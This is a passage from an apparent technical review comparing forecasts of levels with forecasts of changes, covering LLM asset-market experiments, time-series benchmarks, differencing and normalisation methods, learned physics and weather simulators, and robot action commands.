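In the other two studies, models both traded shares and forecast prices. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each of 20 copies of a model 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 percent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, every share turned into 14 units of cash. The fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout. In each period, the models saw the market's history and their own notes, forecast prices up to ten periods ahead and placed orders.

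Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models and compared them with 19 human markets. The typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared distance they report, was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. It was 20.7 for the average human price. They conclude that language models trade too rationally to stand in for people, although Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 produced small bubbles.

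*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reached a different conclusion with 14 models in a similar market that lasted 20 periods. The average price across all its markets rose above 14 and then fell back, as it often does when people trade. The typical distance from 14 was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.03 for DeepSeek V3.

The models in this second study forecast prices, which Ouyang and Sui converted into expected returns. When the latest period's return was 10 percentage points higher, the expected return was about 1.2 points higher for the current period and 4 to 6 points higher over ten periods. Models that forecast a rise were also more likely to buy. Each model wrote its forecasts before its orders in the same reply, which may have strengthened the link between the two.

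### Why the results on bubbles differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bubble. Ouyang and Sui include every period in which the price is above 14. By the standard of Saxena and colleagues, the price would have to stay above 70. The average human price in the trading experiment was far below 70, so a market that closely resembles a human one in one study might not count as a bubble in another.

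Changing only the model can greatly change the results. In the markets of Ouyang and Sui, Llama 3.1 70B was typically 10.7 away from 14, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B was 0.2 away. GPT-3.5 was the least stable model in both studies that included it.

But the choice of model can't explain why the same model behaved differently in two similar markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was typically 0.7 away from 14 in the first trading study and 4.3 away in the second, while GPT-4o was 0.9 and 5.3 away. What the models were told about the fundamental value doesn't explain the difference either. Ouyang and Sui told them that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times, which should have kept prices closer to 14. Henning and colleagues said only that shares would convert to 14 at the end, though they warned twice that late buyers at higher prices could lose money.

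The experiments also differed in length and in how much history the models saw. Henning and colleagues restricted order prices to a set range in each period, which may have slowed any run-up. Chance could also have contributed. If the price is 7 too high throughout one of three markets and exactly right in the other two, the typical distance is 4.0. Finding the cause would require changing the experiments' features one at a time.

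Prompts can move prices. Ouyang and Sui added instructions that strengthened or weakened particular trading habits. Their benchmark result, apparently an average price, was 17.0. Telling every model to chase trends raised it to 22.3, telling them not to lowered it to 15.4, and a prompt against extrapolation lowered it to 14.7. However, the prompts against bubbles also directed attention to the fundamental value, so they may have worked partly by repeating the right answer.

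Memory had mixed effects. In the feedback markets, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied how many of its earlier replies each copy of the model could reread. GPT-4 settled with three or five replies but not with one, even though it always saw the full price history. Saxena and colleagues tried zero, two and four replies with three models and found little effect. Bubbles formed in 56 of 58 markets with Qwen3-14B. Memory also probably doesn't explain the gap between the two trading studies, since both let models keep the same kinds of notes.

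Market rules probably explain why bubbles grew so much larger in the forecasting markets. A forecaster who follows a bubble earns money for accuracy, and the price can rise until forecasts reach 1,000. A trader buys shares with its own cash and loses money on any share it buys above 14 and can't resell.

Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 markets when it generated a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and in none of 40 when Saxena and colleagues switched this reasoning off. The strongest models also used reasoning, but they stayed near 60.

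### Extrapolation in single forecasts

Researchers can measure a model's habits more directly with price histories that its forecasts can't affect.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o to rank ten shares by their return over the next week. They gave it either 12 weeks of past returns as numbers or charts of past prices. When given returns, it weighted the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before, compared with about three times as heavily for people who had ranked the same shares. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, so this extrapolation made the rankings worse.

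The weights were smaller when GPT-4o saw price charts, but they were still largest for recent weeks. This resembles the results of some experiments in which people extrapolated more after seeing returns. But the charts were images of daily prices and the returns were weekly numbers, so GPT-4o may have read the charts less precisely. Chen and colleagues varied what GPT-4o saw, but always asked for a ranking by return.

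They also asked GPT-4o for actual return forecasts in about 10,000 monthly cases. Its forecasts averaged 2.2 percent a month, while returns averaged 1.4 percent in the histories it saw and about 1.1 percent in the following month. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found similar optimism in people who forecast returns. Without price forecasts from GPT-4o for comparison, however, it is unclear whether asking for returns made it optimistic.

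Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, measured overreaction in Qwen3-32B and then trained the model to reduce it. In their first test, they gave the model 40 values of a simulated series and had it forecast the changes to the next two values. The model therefore forecast each value twice, first from two periods ahead and then, with a revised forecast, from one period ahead. The coefficient relates forecast errors to these revisions. If the model revises a forecast up by 10 and the outcome then falls short of the revised forecast by an average of 4.6, the coefficient is −0.46. It is zero if revisions don't predict errors.

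In the second test, the model received 12 monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and forecast the next month's return. Here the coefficient measures how much the forecast rises when the latest return is one percentage point higher.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | −0.456 | −0.073 |
| Random walk | −0.260 | −0.027 |
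| Latest stock return | +0.394 | −0.120 |

Gao and colleagues left the model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones. For the simulated series, they trained on about 30,000 examples, each with the best possible forecast as the answer. After training, the coefficients were no longer significantly different from zero. For shares, they trained on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on returns from 2016 to 2024. This training changed the model from extending recent movements to expecting them to partly reverse.

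Prompts worked less well. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the stock coefficient slightly, to 0.430. A warning that explained extrapolation lowered it to 0.234. The same warning moved the random walk coefficient from −0.260 to −0.150 but barely changed the white noise coefficient.

Asking models to forecast changes may itself explain much of the result for white noise. If a model always answers "zero", its revision is the latest change in the series and its error is the next change. Neighbouring changes in white noise have a correlation of −0.5, so this model's coefficient would be −0.5, close to the −0.456 that Gao and colleagues measured. On a random walk, its coefficient would be zero. Always answering "zero" therefore can't explain the −0.260 measured there, which is better evidence of real overreaction.

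The stock coefficient of 0.394 is well below the threshold of 1.05 for positive feedback, and would total only about 0.8 even if the model applied it over two periods. Yet bubbles formed in 40 percent of the same model's markets. The model may extrapolate much more strongly from a smoothly rising price than from a list of noisy monthly returns. Gao and colleagues tested the trained model only on single forecasts, so its effect on a market is unknown.

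### Isolating the format

These experiments do not show whether a model forecasts differently when asked for a return instead of a price. The closest evidence comes from a prompt that Saxena and colleagues gave to Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning switched off. The prompt included several ways to extrapolate, such as quadratic curves, exponential curves and modelling returns instead of prices. With this prompt, the share of markets with bubbles rose from zero to 52 percent. But the prompt also included instructions to think step by step and extend trends, and the model still answered with a price.

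A first test could use one fixed price history, such as the one Saxena and colleagues used in a separate check of how aggressively models extrapolate. They showed models prices that rose from 53.65 to 63.49 and then 67.47, and asked for the price two periods later. Repeating the last price gives 67.5, repeating the last change twice gives 75.4 and repeating the last return twice gives 76.2. Researchers could show this history to copies of a model, ask half for the price and half for the total percentage change from 67.47, and convert the percentages into prices. With no feedback, any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts would come from the format of the question.

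The next step would be to run the full market in both formats, using the design that Hanaki and colleagues used with students. Every group would have to use the same model and reasoning setting. The limits on forecasts should correspond to the same prices in both formats, which they did not in the student markets.

Qwen3-32B would be a good model to start with because it forms bubbles only some of the time, which leaves room for an increase. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of markets with bubbles, researchers would need about 97 markets in each format. Saxena and colleagues ran 15 with this model.

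Researchers would also need to check for unit errors. If a model writes 0.03 to mean 3 percent and the software reads it as 0.03 percent, the software records a forecast of almost no change. Enough of these errors would make the return format look more stable than it is.

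## Forecasting benchmarks that compare levels with changes

Forecasting benchmarks score models on recorded series, such as electricity use or share prices, so the forecasts cannot affect the data. The choice between levels and changes therefore affects only the models' errors and how researchers measure them. The same forecast can look excellent when scored on levels and worthless when scored on changes.

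### A high score for repeating yesterday's price

R-squared, a common score, is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts account for. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and always forecasting the average outcome scores 0.

Suppose a share price follows a random walk whose daily changes have a variance of 1, and a model simply repeats yesterday's price. Its mean squared error is 1. Over n days, the variance of a random walk around its own average is typically about n/6, so over 250 trading days (roughly a year) it is about 42. The model's R-squared is then 1 − 1/42, or 97.6 percent. Over 25 days it would be about 76 percent, and over 1,000 days 99.4 percent. R-squared rises because the price varies more over a longer test, even though the model is no more skilful.

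Now suppose the previous evening's news accounts for 5 percent of the variance in each day's change. The table compares three models over 250 days.

| Forecast | R-squared on prices | R-squared on changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's price | 97.6% | 0% |
| Yesterday's price, adjusted for the news | 97.7% | 5% |
| Yesterday's price plus random noise with a variance of 1 | 95.2% | −100% |

When the models are scored on prices, the only one with any skill beats plain copying by 0.1 points, and the one that adds noise still scores 95 percent, but the three are easy to tell apart when they are scored on changes.

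Researchers can score a model trained on price levels by how well it predicts changes, without retraining it, by subtracting the last known price from each forecast. If they train on changes or returns instead, the model can't lower its error by copying the last known price, so the training error itself shows whether the model has learned anything.

### Nine models over 336 steps

Besides the simulations, Yang tested nine models on 20 real series, including cryptocurrencies, share indices, oil, exchange rates, temperature and road traffic. Each model learned to predict the next change from the previous 96. Yang then rolled each model out for 336 steps and added up the predicted changes. The table shows the average absolute error in the level over all 336 steps, in units of the series' standard deviation in the training data. The leaky sum, the remedy described earlier, multiplies the running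 total by 0.9 before each addition.

| Model | Plain sum | Leaky sum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.80 | Not applied | – |
| DLinear | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4% |
| MLP | 1.56 | 0.90 | 43% |
| LSTM | 1.57 | 0.90 | 43% |
| PatchTST | 1.74 | 0.87 | 50% |
| iTransformer | 1.74 | 0.89 | 49% |
| TCN | 1.75 | 0.88 | 50% |
| GRU | 1.77 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Transformer | 3.80 | 0.97 | 75% |

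Linear autoregression, which forecasts each change as a weighted sum of past changes, did best. Seven neural networks had errors of about 1.6 to 3.8. Yang writes in the abstract that every neural architecture diverged, but the error of DLinear, a simple linear model that handles the trend separately, stayed at 0.90.

Linear autoregression also adds up its predicted changes, so the adding can't be the whole problem. Yang attributes the extra error to biased and correlated predictions. A very small bias is enough to produce about the same average error as most of the neural networks. If a model's predicted changes are too high by 0.01 standard deviations, the error is too small to notice one step ahead, but the forecast is 3.36 too high by the last step and 1.69 too high on average.

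Feeding predictions back into the model could also have caused the divergence. To check, Yang gave three of the networks the true past at every step and still added up their predicted changes. Their average error was 2.3, compared with 1.8 when they received their own predictions. Yang concludes that the summation, not the feedback, causes the extra error. The same three networks average 2.4 in the table above, so the difference between 2.3 and 1.8 may just reflect variation between runs, but removing the feedback clearly didn't solve the problem.

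### Letting old predictions fade

The leaky sum needs no retraining. A predicted change keeps 90 percent of its weight after one step, 48 percent after seven and 1 percent after 44, so a constant bias of 0.01 per step never adds up to more than 0.1.

This reduced the errors of the seven diverging networks by 43 to 75 percent at 336 steps. The average reduction was only about 3 percent at 24 steps, where little error had accumulated. The largest improvement was on road traffic, where the networks' average error fell from 7.07 to 1.06.

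Fading also shrinks correct predictions. It would therefore have raised the error of linear autoregression by 9.3 percent, so Yang didn't apply it there. On the S&P 500 share index, the networks' average error rose from 0.90 to 0.96. At 24 steps, the MLP's error rose by 11 percent, and DLinear did slightly worse at every horizon up to 192 steps.

None of the repaired networks beat linear autoregression, even when Yang chose the best fading factor for each series with hindsight. The remedy may work mainly by keeping forecasts close to the last known level, since with a factor of 0.9 the total predicted change can't exceed ten times the largest single predicted change. On the four series that Yang classes as nearly stationary, the remedy reduced the error from 3.53 to 1.10. If such a series is normally distributed and behaves in the test as it did in training, the long-range error is about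 1.13 for a no-change forecast and about 0.80 for always forecasting the average. Yang's error tables don't include either forecast.

Yang also trained versions of the networks to output all 336 future changes at once. These versions did about as well as the repaired ones, with an error of 1.04 on the nearly stationary series. Neural networks can therefore learn changes over a long horizon without diverging.

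The networks were small (the Transformer had a single layer), and Yang trained most of them only once. When Yang repeated the training from three random starting points, the Transformer's error with the plain sum had a standard deviation of 5.4, larger than the 3.80 in the table. The Transformer's 75 percent gain is therefore very imprecise. All nine models predicted changes, so this experiment doesn't show how they would have performed predicting levels.

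### Why slow error growth can mislead

In a separate comparison on 16 data sets, Yang trained five models on both targets, with all steps forecast at once. The error at step 336 was about 14 times the error at step 1 for changes and about 5 times for levels.

The ratio depends on the error at the first step, so a lower ratio doesn't show that levels give better forecasts. Suppose a change model's error rises from 0.1 at step 1 to 1.4 at step 336, while a level model's error rises from 0.4 to 2.0. The level model's error grows by a factor of 5, compared with 14 for the change model, but it is larger at both steps. With these growth factors, the change model has the lower error at step 336 whenever the level model's first error is more than 2.8 times as large as its own. A gap of that size is plausible, because a level model first has to learn to copy the last value.

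In an extreme case, a model always forecasts 100 for a price that stays near 150. Its error remains about 50 at every step, whereas the error of the best possible forecast of a random walk grows 18-fold over 336 steps, under the square-root law.

DLinear also raises the average for levels. Its error grew 13-fold, while the other four models' errors grew between 2.6-fold and 3.4-fold. DLinear can easily copy the last value, so its error may have grown by a larger factor only because its first error was smaller. Yang reports only growth rates and ratios for this comparison, not the errors needed to decide between the targets.

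### Two data sets released as changes

Researchers can also test models on changes without realising it. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) examined nine data sets used to test graph neural networks, which forecast a quantity at many linked places, such as road sensors. They found that a popular software library distributes two of them, Chickenpox (weekly cases in 20 places) and PedalMe (weekly deliveries in 15), as first differences.

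Differencing weakens slow patterns and strengthens fast ones. In weekly data, a yearly cycle moves little from one week to the next, so differencing reduces its variance to 1.5 percent of the original. Differencing also quadruples the variance of a fluctuation that changes sign every week. In the original Chickenpox series, cases were strongly correlated with cases up to 12 weeks earlier. In the released, differenced version, the main correlation was a negative one between one week's change and the next, which is typical of over-differencing.

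Martin and colleagues trained 13 models on both versions of Chickenpox. They measured generalisation by the gap between each model's test and training errors, as a percentage of its training error. They write that the gap was wider on changes for 12 of the 13 models, but their table shows this only for the 11 neural networks. The two ARIMA models had a slightly narrower gap on changes.

A low test error relative to training error doesn't guarantee a good forecast. When the models predicted levels, a network called AGCRN had the highest test error of all, even though that error was 25.5 percent below its training error.

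Martin and colleagues standardised each version separately, so the test errors on the two versions are not directly comparable. Dividing each error by ARIMA's error on the same version gives a rough comparison, provided ARIMA forecasts equally well from both. The table gives these ratios for five of the networks.

| Model | Test error, levels | Test error, changes | Relative to ARIMA, levels | Relative to ARIMA, changes |
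|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.550 | 0.827 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DCRNN | 0.525 | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GConvGRU | 0.537 | 0.799 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| EvolveGCN-O | 0.548 | 1.070 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| A3T-GCN | 0.561 | 1.069 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| T-GCN | 0.575 | 1.041 | 1.05 | 1.26 |

By this measure, DCRNN and GConvGRU did about equally well on both versions. The other three roughly matched ARIMA on levels but did 26 to 29 percent worse on changes. Always forecasting the average change would give an error of about 1, so these three seem to have learned nothing useful from the changes. On levels, they could at least learn to stay close to recent values.

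The models received only the previous four values. When those values are changes, they show how the current number of cases compares with recent weeks, but not whether it is high by historical standards. A historically high number would suggest that cases will soon fall.

ARIMA's errors also show how much the score depends on the target. The model accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in levels and 17 percent of the variance in changes, although its forecasts may have been nearly the same for both targets.

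Martin and colleagues recommend using the original levels in future work. Their evidence comes mainly from Chickenpox, because PedalMe covers only 36 weeks, too few to show clear patterns in either version.

### Where differencing improved forecasts

The GatedLinear model of Tan and colleagues combines three simple forecasts. One extends the trend and seasonal pattern, one adds up predicted changes, and one repeats recent cycles. The model learns how much weight to give each forecast for every variable and every step ahead.

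Tan and colleagues removed each forecast in turn and retrained the model on four data sets. Errors rose by an average of 1.93 percent without the predicted changes, 2.07 percent without the trend and seasonal forecast, and 1.60 percent without the repeated cycles. Predicted changes helped most on weather data, where removing them raised the squared error by 5.6 percent, and least on electricity use, where it rose by 0.8 percent.

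The trained model generally gave predicted changes more weight at short horizons than at long ones. It also gave them more weight for variables whose average had shifted during training. Both patterns fit the theory, since predicted changes adapt to a new level but accumulate errors over longer horizons. The gain may be small partly because GatedLinear also normalises every input window, which already partly protects the other two forecasts from shifts.

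*Differencing the Diffusion Trajectory toward Uncertain Components for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Tian and Song, 2026) uses differencing in another way. Its forecaster is a diffusion model, which learns to recover a real series from versions with increasing amounts of random noise and can then turn pure noise into a plausible future. As the noise increases, the method also gradually mixes in the second differences of the series, which are the changes in its changes.

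For the series 100, 102, 104, 106, the changes are 2, 2, 2 and the second differences are 0, 0. Second differences therefore leave out the level and any steady trend, which the model can infer from the past values it receives. They keep only the rapid movement, which is harder to infer.

Adding second differences to an otherwise standard diffusion model reduced the squared error on all seven data sets at all four horizons, which ranged from 96 to 720 steps. On electricity use at 96 steps, for example, the error fell from 0.371 to 0.281.

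Su and colleagues then compared different orders of differencing on 84 scores, with three measures for each data set and horizon. Counting ties, second differences were best on 49, third differences on 36 and first differences on 24. At 720 steps, using third differences instead of second raised the squared error from 0.735 to 2.810 on exchange rates and from 0.435 to 1.130 on electricity use, but halved it on solar power, from 0.485 to 0.242.

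Each round of differencing strengthens rapid fluctuations. For white noise with a variance of 1, first differences have a variance of 2, second differences 6 and third differences 20. Su and colleagues suggest that third differences capture fast changes in periodic series but amplify errors when a series moves away from its past pattern.

These results show that emphasising changes during training can help a model that forecasts levels. They don't show that the network should output changes, because it always outputs levels.

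### Subtracting the last value or the recent average

A model can also get some of the benefits of differencing by forecasting relative to a recent level. NLinear, a simple model from 2023, subtracts the last known value from every value in its input window, makes a linear forecast, and adds the last value back. If the last three prices are 145, 147 and 150, its inputs are −5, −3 and 0, and an output of 1 means a price of 151. Because each output is a difference from the last known value, errors don't add up from step to step.

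A more common method is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. *TimeAPN* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rescaling each input window to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then reversing the rescaling on the forecast. This handles changes in scale as well as in level. If a share price rises from 100 to 1,000 and its daily movements grow tenfold, the rescaled windows look the same as before.

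NLinear and RevIN give a model different starting points. If the network outputs zero, NLinear forecasts the last value and RevIN forecasts the average of the window. For a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1 and a window of 96 values, forecasting the last value gives a mean squared error of 1 at the next step, while forecasting the average gives 32.5. For repeated throws of a die and the same window length, the average is the better starting point, with an error only 1 percent above the variance of a throw. A trained network can correct a poor starting point because its inputs show where the last value lies relative to the average.

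Both methods remove the absolute level from the inputs, so a network cannot learn that a disease usually declines once cases pass 500 unless it receives the original level separately.

RevIN also assumes that the future will have the same average and spread as the input window. Hu and colleagues describe later methods that relax this assumption, including Dish-TS, which predicts a separate average and spread for the future, and SAN, which does so for short slices of the series. Their own method, TimeAPN, also predicts shifts in the timing of cycles. They report that it improved long forecasts on seven data sets and outperformed earlier methods of this kind. These methods bring back part of the original problem, because the model now has to forecast how the reference level will move.

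Yang tested RevIN-style re-centring and found that errors grew at about the same rate as for predicted changes. Choosing a good reference level doesn't make later movements more predictable.

Time-series foundation models train on many different series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Because the series come in different units, the models need to rescale them. Chronos, which Amazon released in 2024, originally divided each series by the average absolute value of its recent history without subtracting anything. This turns a price that moves between 999 and 1,001 into a series that moves between 0.999 and 1.001, so the movements remain tiny compared with the level. Subtracting the recent average before dividing would make the movements much easier to see.

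Yang suggests using the leaky sum with foundation models that forecast step by step, such as TimesFM, but didn't test any. The leaky sum would help only if the model's forecasts drift, and the software would first have to convert them to changes.

### Levels among the inputs of economic forecasts

A forecaster who predicts changes must still decide whether the inputs should also be changes. In *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) varied the form of the inputs and compared five machine learning methods and two standard econometric models. They forecast ten monthly American economic indicators over 38 years, always with stationary targets, such as average growth over the coming months.

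An ordinary regression gives the same forecasts whether its inputs are this month's and last month's levels or this month's level and the latest change, because any weighted sum of one pair can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the other. But machine learning methods usually penalise large weights, and the penalty depends on which pair is used, so the choice can change their forecasts.

Suppose the best forecast is half the latest change. A ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights. With two levels as inputs, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With a level and a change as inputs, the weights are 0 and 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. If the best forecast is instead the average of the two levels, the penalties are 0.5 and 1.25 respectively. The choice of inputs therefore affects which relations the model tends to learn, especially when data are scarce.

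Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested adding levels and two kinds of moving average to the usual differenced inputs. A moving average of monthly changes combines the benefits of levels and changes. The average of the last 12 changes equals one-twelfth of the difference between the current level and the level a year ago, so it shows slow movements that would be hard to see in a single month's change.

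Combinations that included levels or moving averages gave the most accurate forecasts for eight of the ten indicators one month ahead and nine of the ten three months ahead. At longer horizons, they were among the best about 80 percent of the time. They helped decision-tree methods most, especially random forests. Because the combinations differed, these results don't show how much levels contributed by themselves.

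Levels are more useful for some series than for others. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that a decision tree that splits the data by the level of a steadily growing series, such as national output, does little more than separate earlier years from later ones.

They also compared two ways of forecasting average growth over several months. One predicts the average directly, and the other predicts each month's growth with a separate model and averages the results. The two are equivalent in ordinary regression but differ in machine learning, because each month's model can have its own inputs and penalties. Forecasting each month separately was better for almost all measures of real economic activity at most horizons, and improved accuracy by as much as 30 percent. Adding up predicted changes can therefore work well when a separate model predicts each one from observed data.

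### Training on levels and changes together

A model can also learn both targets at once. Yadav and Nualart (2025), in *Differential Machine Learning for Time Series Prediction*, trained a small recurrent network to forecast a series and its rate of change up to ten steps ahead. The network used the same internal weights for both, and its training error was:

total error = squared error in levels + λ × squared error in changes

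The designer chooses λ, which sets how much weight the changes get. Yadav and Nualart also stress the importance of scaling the two series so that neither dominates training.

Yadav and Nualart report that the network outperformed several other neural networks on three simulated chaotic systems and on the share price of ACI Worldwide, a software company. The method suits the simulated systems because their equations give exact rates of change. Share prices are noisier, so they first fitted smooth curves to them. For this they suggest the Savitzky–Golay filter, which normally uses prices from before and after each day. Unless researchers prevent it, a smoothed change can therefore contain information about later prices, which would make the forecasts look better than they are. The rival models they name are all neural networks, so the comparison also does not show whether their network forecasts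 the share price better than repeating the last price.

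## Simulators, robots and image generators: the next state or the step towards it

Many systems output a weather map, a series of arm movements or a picture rather than a single number. Their designers still have to choose whether the system predicts a level or a change. Researchers have compared the two on the same task in simulators of physical systems, robots that copy demonstrations, and image generators.

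### Two forms of simulator and two places for the loss

A learned simulator is a neural network that imitates a slower physics program. Its input is the state of a system, such as the speed of a fluid at every point on a grid, and its output leads to the state a moment later. The network, N, can work in two ways:

- direct prediction: new state = N(old state)
- residual prediction: new state = old state + N(old state)

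Researchers in this field call the change the "residual". A designer who chooses residual prediction must also decide whether the loss (the error that training reduces) compares states or changes.

On the first step of a rollout, a loss on the state and a loss on the change are identical because the simulator starts from the true state. They differ when training covers several steps. Suppose the true temperature goes from 20 to 23 to 25 degrees, but the simulator's first step only reaches 22. On the second step, the loss on the state is lowest if the network adds 3 to reach 25, while the loss on the change is lowest if it adds 2, the true change, and ends at 24. If a simulator is off by 1 on the first of four steps and then predicts the other three changes correctly, its total squared error is 4 measured on states and 1 measured on changes.

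*Thermalizer* (Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna, 2025) compared direct prediction with both kinds of residual prediction in simulators of turbulent fluids. The residual simulators were significantly more accurate over 200 steps. Those with the loss on the change did best, even though the loss on the state trains the network to correct its earlier errors. The paper reports this result in one sentence, without figures.

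Even this version eventually failed. In one type of flow, errors became visible after about 3,500 steps, and the simulation had diverged completely by step 5,000. Accuracy over a short rollout did not reliably predict stability over a long one. A network with 48 million parameters was more accurate at first than one with 0.5 million, but it became unstable sooner. Stability also varied greatly with the network's random initial parameters.

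Pedersen and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a second network, trained on single snapshots of the fluid to recognise and remove noise. When a simulated state looks too noisy, this network cleans it before the simulation continues. All the simulations they tested then stayed stable for 10,000 steps, in one case with an average of only about 140 cleaning steps. The first network predicts changes and the second corrects the level, much as an error-correction model does in economics.

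### How each form amplifies a small error

Suppose a simulated state is slightly wrong. After the next step, its error is roughly:

new error = fresh error + a × old error

The fresh error is the mistake the network would have made from the true state. The factor a measures how strongly the step amplifies or shrinks an existing error. Training on single steps reduces the fresh error but does not control a.

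For a state with one number, a is the slope of the function that turns the old state into the new one. In direct prediction, this is the slope of the network, which could have any value. In residual prediction, it is 1 plus the slope of the network, because the model adds the network's output to the old state.

A real state contains many numbers, so the factor becomes a matrix called the Jacobian. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies errors in a particular direction. If the largest eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, some small errors grow at every step.

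Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, calculated these eigenvalues for 29 simulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaotic waves. Two of the simulators predicted the next state directly. In the other 27, the network estimated a rate of change, and the simulator multiplied it by the time step and used the result to update the old state. The time step was usually 0.001, so the network's contribution to each new state was tiny.

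The table shows the largest eigenvalue for the two direct simulators and two simple residual ones. The last two columns use their formula for error growth, which assumes that errors are small and every step adds a new error of the same size. Errors are given as multiples of the error after one step.

| Simulator | Largest eigenvalue | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
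| Direct, first network type | 1.0493 | 12.5 | 2,475 |
| Direct, second network type | 1.0620 | 13.3 | 6,590 |
| Residual, either network type | 1.0002 | 10.0 | 101 |

After ten steps, the simulators differ little. By step 100, amplification has made the direct simulators' errors at least 24 times as large, relative to their one-step error. The direct simulators' actual errors stopped growing within a few tens to a few hundreds of steps, because by then the simulation no longer resembled the true state at all. The residual simulators' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

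A residual simulator can have an eigenvalue close to 1 without having learned anything, because a network that always outputs zero gives a no-change forecast, whose eigenvalues are exactly 1. Ainslie and colleagues therefore estimated the largest eigenvalue from the linear part of the equation and got 1.00025. The two residual simulators had values of 1.00018 and 1.00020, so they had learned roughly the right rate of growth.

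A good eigenvalue does not guarantee a good simulation either. Several residual simulators drifted from realistic behaviour in the longest rollouts because new errors kept adding up, as they do in time-series forecasts.

The small time step also made the residual form look especially good. Suppose a disturbance fades at a rate of 30 times its size per unit of time. With a time step of 0.001, each step multiplies the disturbance by 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so it shrinks. With a time step of 0.1, each step multiplies it by 1 − 3 = −2, so it doubles in size and changes sign. Updating the state with a rate of change calculated from the old state is then unstable, even if the network has learned that rate perfectly.

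Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators*, point to this weakness of simple stepping methods and stabilise a simulator in another way. Their network outputs the next state together with blurred versions of states further ahead, which it then takes as inputs at the following step. In tests on a turbulent fluid, 93 percent of 100 simulations remained stable over a period ten times as long as the training data, compared with 38 percent for the best alternative, which used two past states as inputs. A simulator that outputs the next state can therefore remain stable for a long time.

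### Weather models use both forms

In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI weather models for two simulated years, mostly in steps of six hours. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European weather centre ECMWF, output the change in the weather. (Ainslie and colleagues list GraphCast among the direct models, but it adds its output to the previous state.)

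Neither model remained stable for every variable. GraphCast's forecasts began to grow without limit after 315 to 453 days, depending on the variable. AIFS broke down after 21 days on one measure of air pressure patterns, but it remained stable for the full two years on several other variables. Among the models that output the next state, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's SFNO remained stable for all nine variables tested, while FourCastNet broke down within 12 days.

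These models differ in much more than their targets, so Lehmann and colleagues also trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO from scratch with each target. Both were stable when they predicted the next state, apart from one upper-air temperature in some SFNO runs. When Aurora predicted the change instead, its temperature forecasts became unstable after 72 days. But SFNO became more accurate when it predicted the change, in short forecasts and in its seasonal cycle.

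Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from a connection in SFNO that carries the input directly to the end of the network, whereas Aurora's shortcuts are all inside the network. The same change of target can help one architecture and ruin another. They list absolute targets among the key factors for stability, but their SFNO result shows that this does not hold for every architecture.

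A short test can be misleading. Aurora broke down after 72 days, or 288 steps at four steps a day, so a 200-step comparison like the one in *Thermalizer* would have missed it.

A direct model can be very stable if it has learned to turn an unrealistic input into realistic weather. When Lehmann and colleagues added noise to the starting conditions, Aurora and SFNO removed it and went on to forecast plausible weather. Aurora even recovered when it started from a picture of a cat. In GraphCast, however, the effect of the noise grew exponentially.

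To remove an error of 5 degrees, a residual model has to output a correction of −5 degrees, while a direct model only has to output a normal temperature. This might explain why Aurora was less stable with the residual target, although the experiments didn't test it. A residual model can still learn such corrections. When Lehmann and colleagues started AIFS with January weather but gave it a June date, its forecast moved to June conditions within days.

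The eigenvalues suggest that the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most of the direct simulators' eigenvalues were close to zero, so errors in most directions shrank quickly, but the simulators failed because a few eigenvalues were above 1. Without those few, past errors can die out in a direct model, whereas they persist in a residual model whose eigenvalues are all close to 1.

### Robots that copy demonstrations

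Robots use world models to predict the effects of their actions, and researchers have long used residual prediction in these models. Deisenroth et al. and Nagabandi et al. both trained world models to predict the change in the robot's state. Many newer robots have no world model. They use a policy, learned from human demonstrations, that maps camera images directly to arm commands.

*SPACE* (2026), a study of learning from many different robots, explains that a robot's commands can be absolute or relative. If the gripper is 30 centimetres from the robot's base and should move to 32, the absolute command is "32" and the relative command is "+2". Either kind can describe the gripper's position or the angles of the arm's joints.

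Policies usually predict a sequence of commands, called a chunk, at once. To move a gripper from 30 to 31, 32 and 33, a policy that uses relative commands can output the movement at each step, +1, +1 and +1, or the distance from the gripper's position at the start of the chunk, +1, +2 and +3.

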